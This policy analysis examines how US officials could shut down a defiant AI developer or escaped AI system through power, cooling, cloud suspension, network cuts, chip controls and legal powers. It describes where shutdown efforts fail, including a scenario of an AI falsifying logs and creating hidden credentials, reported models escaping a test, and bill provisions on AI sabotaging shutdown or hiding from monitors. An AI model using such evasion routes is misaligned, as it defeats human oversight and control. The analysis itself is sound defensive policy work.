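The best-known example is in Memphis, where SpaceXAI, then called xAI, installed gas turbines at its first Colossus site because this was faster than waiting for the local grid. The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that aerial images obtained by the Southern Environmental Law Center showed as many as 35 turbines. The company argued that it needed no permit because the turbines would run for less than a year, which the law centre disputed. The company later received a permit for 15 turbines and was reportedly operating 12 in early 2026.

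A company linked to xAI bought a retired power plant for Colossus 2 about a mile away, across the state line in Mississippi, and applied to run 41 gas turbines there. The Justice Department has defended the company's power supply. Anthropic rents capacity at both sites, so a government trying to stop Anthropic by cutting grid power in Memphis would also have to shut down SpaceXAI's turbines.

Other developers are building or buying gas power on a similar scale. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas-fired plant. In Utah, Caterpillar is installing 4 GW of gas generators for one data-centre campus, which is more than Austin's power demand, according to New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). A property company backed by Rick Perry, a former US energy secretary, plans a Texas complex with four nuclear reactors and three gas plants.

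National totals give only an upper limit on the size of this trend. McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* reports that the United States has 125 GW of new gas capacity planned, and cites an estimate by the environmental group Urgewald that about 37% of the gas capacity proposed in the past two years is linked to data centres. The Next Web's *AI has triggered the biggest gas-plant building boom in history* (2026) also describes a record construction boom. These figures combine plants that bypass the grid with plants that supply it. For instance, the three new gas plants for Meta's Louisiana data centre belong to Entergy, a utility that could still disconnect the data centre. Many of the planned plants may also be late, because turbine makers have long backlogs and a new buyer could wait years.

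On-site gas generators depend on a continuous pipeline supply, whereas diesel generators draw on a tank at the site. Few sites can store much gas, and a gigawatt of gas generation burns around nine million cubic feet an hour at typical turbine efficiency. If the pipeline company closes the valve, the turbines stop soon afterwards, and the site is left with whatever batteries, diesel and grid connection it has. A government therefore has to coordinate two shutdowns, of the grid connection and the gas supply, possibly with different companies and in different states, but the site can't run indefinitely once both are cut.

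A nuclear reactor would be a harder case, since its fuel lasts for many months. Shutting it down would require people in the control room.

### Cooling and entry to the building

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. In an AI data centre, water typically runs through metal plates on top of the chips to carry the heat away. If the flow stops, the chips have to slow down or shut off within minutes to avoid damage. The pumps and chillers also need power, so a data centre's backup generators have to supply them as well as the servers.

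Cutting off the water main is less reliable. Some sites cool themselves by evaporating water and need a constant supply. Colossus used more than 11 million gallons in one September, or about 370,000 gallons a day. Other sites circulate the same water in a closed loop and release the heat through fans, so they need very little from the mains. A government would have to know which kind of system a site used, and with either kind, a site with storage tanks could keep running for a while after the water was cut off.

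Entering the building is simpler and works whatever the source of power. Someone inside can stop the generators, open the breakers between them and the servers, or pull out the network cables. A typical data centre in Loudoun County has only a few dozen operating staff, according to The Atlantic. Staff could lock the doors or refuse to help, but they couldn't hold a building against police for long.

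Emergency workers on site can shut down a data centre by cutting both its main power and its backup generators. Firefighters in the United Arab Emirates did this on March 1, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, after objects struck an AWS data centre and started a fire. CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* quotes Amazon as saying that the fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators" while it fought the blaze. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes*.

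The staff presumably wanted the firefighters there, since this was a fire. A defiant operator might obstruct an official trying to do the same thing, but the switches would be in the same place.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The attack that caused the fire was one of several on data centres during the war. AWS confirmed that drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting did further damage, according to Fortune (2026). The outages interrupted banking, payments and other services for millions of people.

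Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again later that month, the company told The National (2026). Another strike followed at the start of April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies by name. *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (MEA Tech Watch, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified the site as Amazon's and that Amazon didn't comment.

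Some of the other reports are based on Iranian claims. The Revolutionary Guards said in April that they had also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, as bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reported. In July they said missiles had "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's site in Bahrain, but AWS's public status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

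The AWS sites with confirmed damage were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). That week AWS announced it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (a zone is one or more data centres with separate power and networking). Its Bahrain region was effectively out of service, with damage in several zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). AWS was working to replace the equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

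Physical force can therefore stop a data centre for much longer than a power cut can, even when the attacker has no access to the grid or the building. A government acting on its own territory would have little need for drones, because it could send in police and leave the equipment intact. The attacks also showed that closing a building, by any method, does not necessarily stop the work done there. By September, most of AWS's customers in the two countries had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible.

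## Cloud operators, networks and chips as other points of control

Cutting the power is a slow way to stop a data centre that has its own generators. The company that owns the machines can stop all of them, or only the ones a particular customer is using, with a few commands. Officials who have that company's cooperation have little need to cut the power.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the levels at which someone could interrupt an AI system, from the hardware to the software and communications it uses. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control of the switch, and that organisation may not be the developer. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. For instance, a firm can block a single network address or disconnect many.

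The table applies this idea to a conflict between a government and a developer. The times are rough estimates and assume that whoever holds the switch cooperates.

| Level | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Developer; clouds that resell the model | Close one user's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Minutes to hours |
| Software that runs the machines | Cloud operator | Stop one customer | Stop every customer at a site | Minutes to hours |
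| Network | Telecoms firms; site operator | Block one address | Disconnect the whole site | Minutes per link, longer to find every link |
| Building and power | Utility; site operator; police | Switch off some servers | Shut the whole site | Seconds to about two days |
| Chip supply | Chip designers and factories | Refuse one buyer | Halt production | Months |

Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive switch that will halt an incident. To do that, policymakers need to know where the trouble comes from, who owns the switch and how to check that it worked. When the trouble is a company, officials know the source from the start, but finding everyone who holds a switch and confirming that the models have stopped is harder.

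### Withdrawing access to a model

In June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to take two of the most capable AI models offline worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on June 12, requiring a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later.

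The letter came only about a day after the alarm that prompted it. The shutdown went much further than the letter's wording, presumably because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. But it worked only because Anthropic obeyed, since the company kept its weights and its rented machines and could have turned the models back on at any time.

A defiant developer would ignore such a letter, and it would also control any shutdown software it had built. Axios reported that AI companies are already building such software, and that researchers don't know whether it would stop a system designed to evade it. If a company refused to use its shutdown software, the government would need someone else to act.

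### Suspending a tenant

A cloud operator can cut off a developer that rents its computing. A cloud customer starts work by sending requests to the operator's management software, which checks the customer's credentials, assigns machines and connects them to storage and the network. To suspend the customer, the operator uses the same software to reject those credentials, stop the machines and lock the stored files. Staff can do this from an office, and backup generators don't prevent it. A developer that rents whole buildings may run more of its own software on the machines, in which case the operator might have to unplug network cables or switch off racks of servers, which the operator's staff can usually do.

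Suspension is more precise than a power cut. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceXAI could stop Anthropic's work without interrupting its own or Cursor's. Suspension also leaves less time to react, because the developer can lose its running models and access to the stored weights at once.

A cloud operator's control may also reach further than a power company's. A US utility can't disconnect a data centre in Malaysia, but an American cloud company, working from the United States, can shut out a tenant there. According to an analysis in Lawfare, European policymakers worry about this power because they believe a provider subject to US law must obey US orders whatever its contracts promise. Whether US law lets officials order a provider to cut off an AI developer is a separate question.

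Amazon used this power against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon gave notice on January 9, saying Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence, and cut off its hosting around midnight on January 10, Pacific time. Parler sued, but on January 21 a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler came back on February 15 with another hosting company. It needed only ordinary servers, which many firms rent out. A leading AI developer would have far more trouble replacing hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

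Microsoft moved much more slowly in 2025. On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15. On September 25, 50 days after the report, the company's president told employees that Microsoft had disabled only specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

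The unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in a Dutch data centre but appears to have moved them out of the country before then, within days of the article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said they had expected the cut-off, had backed everything up and had lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the reported transfer makes their account plausible.

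A model's weights are much easier to move than the data Unit 8200 moved. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, one four-thousandth as much. If an operator investigates publicly for weeks before suspending a developer, the developer will probably have copied the weights elsewhere by then.

Microsoft's delay came partly from its refusal to look at the customer's files. Smith wrote that the company relied instead on its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access. If a government wanted to stop a developer altogether, the operator would need to know only which accounts belonged to the developer. Access to the files would matter much more if officials wanted to stop one dangerous project and leave the rest of the developer's business alone.

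### Operators with a stake in their tenant

Amazon and Microsoft both chose to cut off customers in which they owned no stake. AI developers have closer ties to their cloud operators. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on computing from each. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. An operator that suspended one of these developers would damage its own investment and lose one of its largest customers, so it might stall or go to court first.

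The June 2026 shutdown is some evidence that these ties don't guarantee loyalty. It began when Amazon security researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But passing on a warning hurts an operator much less than suspending a tenant, and Amazon also sells its own AI models. Rasser objects that the government acted on one company's claims about another, and that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated them. An operator that is both investor and competitor could be too slow to suspend a developer if it puts its investment first, or too quick if it puts its own models first.

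Officials would also need several operators to act at about the same time. Anthropic rents from at least five, so it could try to move its most important work to any that had not yet suspended its service.

Asking a cloud operator to suspend a developer does not work when the two are the same firm. If Google defied the government, a request to suspend Google DeepMind would go to the same managers who were already refusing to cooperate. The same is true of Meta and SpaceXAI. Officials could still fine the company, arrest its managers or send police into the buildings, but these measures would be slower and less precise than a remote suspension. The engineers who know which machines run the model would work for the company, so police might have to shut down an entire site. At Google, that could interrupt search, email and the work of thousands of cloud customers.

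### Disconnecting a site from the network

Large data centres usually have fibre-optic cables from several telecoms carriers, which enter the building at different points so that one accident can't take the site offline. Big operators also have private lines between their own sites. Isolating a data centre requires every carrier to switch off its circuits, or someone to unplug the cables where they enter the building. Carriers can also stop passing on the routing information that directs internet traffic to the site. This is quick to do and easy to reverse, but it doesn't affect private lines.

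Disconnecting a data center from the network cuts off users' access to the model at once, but the chips keep running. A training run with all its chips and data in one building could therefore continue, but a run spread over several sites would stop.

If a government cuts a developer's network connections but misses one, that connection can undo much of the effect, because text files are small. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many households can buy, carries 125 megabytes, or about 20,000 such answers, every second. It could also carry a 2-terabyte file of model weights out of the building in about four and a half hours.

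Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using the same gap between text and training data. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but limit the flow in and out of the group. The chips could still answer questions, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible with small changes to existing technology, if inspectors have physical access. A government could therefore restrict training by slowing a site's connections, but to end inference for outside users it would have to find every connection.

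A site's operator knows all of its connections, while each carrier may know only its own. SpaceXAI would probably be the hardest developer to isolate, because its parent company, SpaceX, also runs the satellite internet service Starlink.

Cutting the network is still useful before a power cut, because the developer then can't send its weights elsewhere while the generators run.

### Stopping the supply of chips

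Chip factories are the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain, but closing them would not stop machines that already work. If a developer planned to expand its computing as fast as the world's stock of AI computing, about 3.3-fold a year, and its deliveries stopped, it would have about 90% of its planned computing after one month, 55% after six months and 30% after a year. It could keep running everything it ran when deliveries stopped for as long as the hardware lasted, usually years.

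A supply cut is also hard to limit to one company. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their chips through cloud operators, so refusing chips to Amazon would hurt all of Amazon's customers. Most of the factories that make advanced chips are in Taiwan, so the US government would have to block imports or get a foreign government to cooperate.

Restricting the supply of chips makes more sense as a way to slow the whole industry than to stop one developer. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, reasoning that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They see no technological obstacle to shutting the factories, and say rival states could confirm the closure with satellite images and electricity monitoring. They argue that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades,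 even without controls on existing chips, depending on how soon it starts. The stock of installed chips has grown a great deal since they wrote.

### Chips that need permission to run

Several researchers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves. In one 2024 proposal, described in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a small extra processor would hold a cryptographic certificate that works as a licence. A regulator would renew the licence periodically and could revoke it early. The processor would check that the certificate was genuine and current, and the AI chip would stop or slow down if it wasn't.

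The speed of such a system would depend on the length of the licence. If licences lasted 30 days and renewal dates were evenly spread, a regulator that stopped renewing a developer's licences would halt half of that developer's chips after 15 days and all of them after 30. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but any failure at the regulator would also stop law-abiding users' chips sooner. A chip designed to shut down on a remote command could stop almost immediately.

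A control built into the chip would work wherever the chip was, even in a building that the developer owns or one that officials have never found. If every new chip had this control, about half of the world's AI computing would have it after seven months at the current rate of growth.

Chip-based monitoring and restriction don't yet exist in a form that a government could rely on. In 2025, Barnett and his co-authors gave this technology their lowest readiness rating, meaning that it lacked "even functional prototypes". They gave their highest rating to data-centre controls, including switches that cut off chips. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can control which other chips it communicates with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

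Nvidia opposes building kill switches or backdoors into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. Reber argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in equipment that includes medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls.

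A licence limited to large data-centre chips would not affect the scanners and radar. It would still create a single point of failure, because anyone who gained control of the switch, or broke it by accident, could stop much of the world's AI at once. Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) adds the commercial objection that buyers at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. Nvidia has an interest in that argument because it wants to sell chips abroad, but buyers would be right that the government had gained the power to do this.

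### What Congress is considering

The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, focuses on locating chips. The original text, in Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips, to stop them being smuggled to China. It would also order a study of further mechanisms, including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Under later wording, quoted in the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

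The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable ways to verify a chip's location, including on-site audits, certification by American owners and electronic "pings". In a ping check, a trusted server contacts the chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 km of cable away.

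The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The company had already announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

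By December 9, 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Location checks could help officials find American chips that have gone missing abroad, but officials would still need cooperation from whoever runs the chips, or from the host country's government, to stop them.

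## Whether officials may lawfully order a shutdown, and how fast

No US statute authorises officials to make an AI developer switch off its models, or to make a utility cut a data centre's power because of what its computers are doing. Officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote for power shortages, wars, sanctions and ordinary crime. Some of these laws can take effect within hours, but mainly against a company's foreign dealings or its crimes. The chokepoint argument's third premise, that officials can order a shutdown lawfully and quickly, is therefore weak when the order is to cut power and stronger when officials act against the company itself.

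### Six steps before the power goes off

Colgan and colleagues examined US authority over the places where leading American models are in active use. They considered a moderately dangerous system that has escaped its operators but runs on identifiable machines. They left out international coordination, controls inside the models and the general security of the grid. They arranged the possible responses as a ladder of six steps.

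| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the business using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
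| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges, building operator | Officials miss a connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computing abroad |

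In the example, a firm loses control of its adapted cyber model, and the victims include utilities and hospital systems. Step 1 fails because of the falsified logs. Step 2 fails because the system has created extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list. Step 3 fails because the original developer's licence covers only what the firm may build and sell. Meanwhile, the system extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do.

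Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms won't act, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". The obstacles include finding the machines, backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

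A defiant developer would refuse to take the first three steps, so the government would have to start at the fourth. In other ways a company is easier to deal with, because it has contracts and invoices that show where its models run, and a judge can order its managers to produce them. The legal uncertainty is much the same in both cases.

### Laws about electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is the federal government's main emergency power over electricity. During a war, or when the energy secretary finds an emergency such as a power shortage, the secretary can order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The order needs no notice or hearing, so it can take effect the same day. But these are all powers to supply electricity, so an order meant only to deny it to one customer would be hard to fit into that wording. During a winter storm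 in January 2026, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres, which freed power for others while the computers kept running.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, allows broader orders but in fewer situations. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order whatever emergency measures the secretary considers necessary to protect the most important parts of the grid. Each order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed. A cyberattack on the grid could qualify, so this may be the best federal power for cutting off an AI system that is attacking the electricity supply, though it wouldn't apply to a developer that didn't interfere with the grid.

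Under state law, a utility generally must serve anyone who pays and follows its terms, which state regulators approve. Those terms usually allow disconnection after a warning for unpaid bills and immediately for hazards such as dangerous wiring, but they don't mention dangerous software. A utility that cut off a paying data centre because an official asked by phone could be sued, and its lawyers would probably advise it to wait for a written order from someone with clear authority.

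Texas, which has more of the known large AI sites than any other state, has gone furthest in preparing to disconnect them. Its Senate Bill 6 of 2025 covers customers that draw 75 MW or more. Those connecting after the end of 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. In a power shortage, the grid operator can also require large customers to reduce demand or run their backup generators. Utilities will be able to cut power to many new AI data centres in Texas, but the law allows this only to protect the grid.

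The Texas governor might be able to do more by declaring a disaster, after which the governor may "commandeer or use any private property" if necessary to cope with it, subject to compensation. The state's definition of a disaster includes a "cybersecurity event". An AI system attacking hospitals from a Texas data centre could plausibly qualify, though a company merely defying the federal government would not. Texas may therefore be a partial exception to the Brown paper's conclusion about state officials.

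### National-security laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, has much stronger penalties. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then immediately freeze property and ban transactions in which any foreign country or person has an interest. Anyone who wilfully violates the order can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A cloud provider that received such an order about one of its tenants would almost certainly obey it.

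The leading developers have foreign customers and investors, so a president could easily show the foreign interest that IEEPA requires, but showing a foreign threat would be harder. A developer that secretly sold its models to a hostile government would probably qualify as a threat, but one whose dispute was only with the US government probably wouldn't. IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, so presidents can't count on courts to read the act broadly.

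Section 706 of the Communications Act could help with step 5, cutting the network. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control. Congress extended this power to wires in 1942, with telephones and telegraphs in mind. It could plausibly cover the fibre-optic cables that connect a data centre, but applying it to the servers would be harder to justify. In a lesser national emergency, the president can close radio stations, which matters for satellite links, but he cannot close wired networks.

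The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put government orders ahead of their other contracts. Officials could use it to claim the machines a developer rents. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for all the computing at a site, the cloud provider would have to move the developer off it, and the act would protect the provider from damages for breaking its contract. Congress did not design the act for this, and a judge might reject an order for computing that the military had no use for. The order could also be expensive, since Anthropic's Memphis capacity alone would cost the government $1.25 billion a month at the price Anthropic has agreed with SpaceX. Most of the act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

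No general law lets officials order Amazon or Google to suspend service to an AI developer, but several laws might have that effect in some circumstances. The cloud provider would have less reason than the developer to challenge their use in court, although its investment in the developer might change that.

### Injunctions and search warrants

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it. The judge can act before hearing from the developer if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for up to 14 more. It binds the developer, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps the developer disobey. Marshals can enforce it, and people who defy it risk jail for contempt.

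The government's main difficulty is finding a legal claim, not acting quickly. Showing that a model is dangerous is not enough, because the government has to point to a law that the defendant is breaking or about to break.

The Coreflood case of 2011 shows what a court can do when the government has such a claim. Criminals had installed Coreflood, a malicious program, on a very large number of computers to steal banking details. The Justice Department sued the unknown operators for fraud and illegal interception. A federal court in Connecticut then let the department replace the criminals' control servers and send the infected machines a command to stop running the software. A runaway AI system that was stealing money could justify a similar order even if nobody was in charge of it. However, Coreflood couldn't look for new machines or argue with anyone, and its operators didn't come to court.

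A large company with excellent lawyers could delay a shutdown by challenging the order in court. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order and still had not complied 41 days later, when the government withdrew its request because it had found another way into the phone. A rogue developer would have a weaker case than Apple, which wasn't accused of anything, but a six-week delay would give the developer enough time to copy its model's weights almost anywhere.

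If officials have evidence of a crime, they can get a search warrant within hours and seize the machines involved. In January 2012 the Justice Department shut down Megaupload, a huge file-sharing service, by arresting its leaders, seizing its web addresses and searching servers that it rented from hosting companies. Officials had prepared in secret, and a grand jury had already indicted the company, but there had been no trial.

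Criminal law is probably the best answer to the fear that an AI company could seize power. A company that hacked government computers or plotted a coup would be committing serious crimes, and its staff could be arrested. If it resisted by force, the president could use troops under the Insurrection Act. A company that was becoming dangerously powerful without breaking any law that officials knew about would be harder to stop lawfully, because officials could get neither a warrant nor an injunction.

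### The steel mills and the limits on presidents

A president could order a shutdown without relying on any statute and claim that the Constitution gives him the power. Harry Truman made a similar claim during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before a strike that he feared would cut the supply of weapons, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure.

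Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected, in 1947, a power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who ordered an AI shutdown today would probably be in the twilight zone, since Congress has neither granted nor clearly refused the power. If Congress granted a narrow shutdown power, a president who went beyond it would be in a weaker position.

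*Youngstown* also shows that an illegal order can work for a while. The government had held the mills for most of eight weeks by the time it lost. An eight-week shutdown might be long enough to resolve a crisis or to ruin the developer. But a court could also block the order within a day.

Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes property, normally requires notice and a hearing, but it is less of an obstacle in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food its inspectors considered rotten without a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards. Pausing a model is easier to defend than destroying food, because the company can restart the model if it wins. An order to delete the weights would need much stronger evidence.

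The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Two wartime cases suggest that the government is more likely to owe compensation if it takes over a data centre's machines than if it orders the centre to stop. The government took over coal mines during a strike in 1943, and the Supreme Court later made it compensate an owner for losses. In 1942 it had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more urgent work. The owners of those mines got nothing, because the court decided in 1958 that the government had only regulated the mines, not taken possession of them. A data centre's owner would usually sue for compensation after the shutdown, so the claim wouldn't delay it.

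### The June 2026 export-control order

The fastest legal route so far has been export-control law, which the Commerce Department used to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is time-stamped 12:12 a.m., less than seven hours later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

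Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It can send one without issuing a public rule or getting a judge's approval. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, usually naming particular buyers. A letter covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

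The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

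Anthropic obeyed anyway, though it objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. A company that plans to stay in business has little reason to test a doubtful order when wilful export violations can carry up to 20 years in prison and the export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court.

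The government then relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that it ended the controls on June 30. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Mayer Brown reports that another developer said, also on June 26, that it was releasing its new models to a small group first because the government had asked it to. Officials may rarely need formal powers if developers know what happened to Anthropic.

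The letter's terms would have done little to stop a hostile developer, even one that obeyed them exactly. A developer that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept using the models inside the company and training new ones. A company trying to gain power over the state would care far more about that internal use than about its foreign customers.

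### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal for a proper shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. A draft dated July 13 gives the power to order a shutdown to the secretary of homeland security, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

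The draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing. It would require a company to maintain a shutdown capability only if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The secretary could give an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Such an incident could be any of these:

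- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", keep the weights and activity records, and confirm that it had acted, which inspectors would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

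The first weakness is that the draft allows a shutdown only after an incident has happened, whereas *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The exemption for testing is also awkward, because the incidents that prompted the bill began in tests. Lieu's office points to OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and roamed the internet for four days. The secretary could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that.

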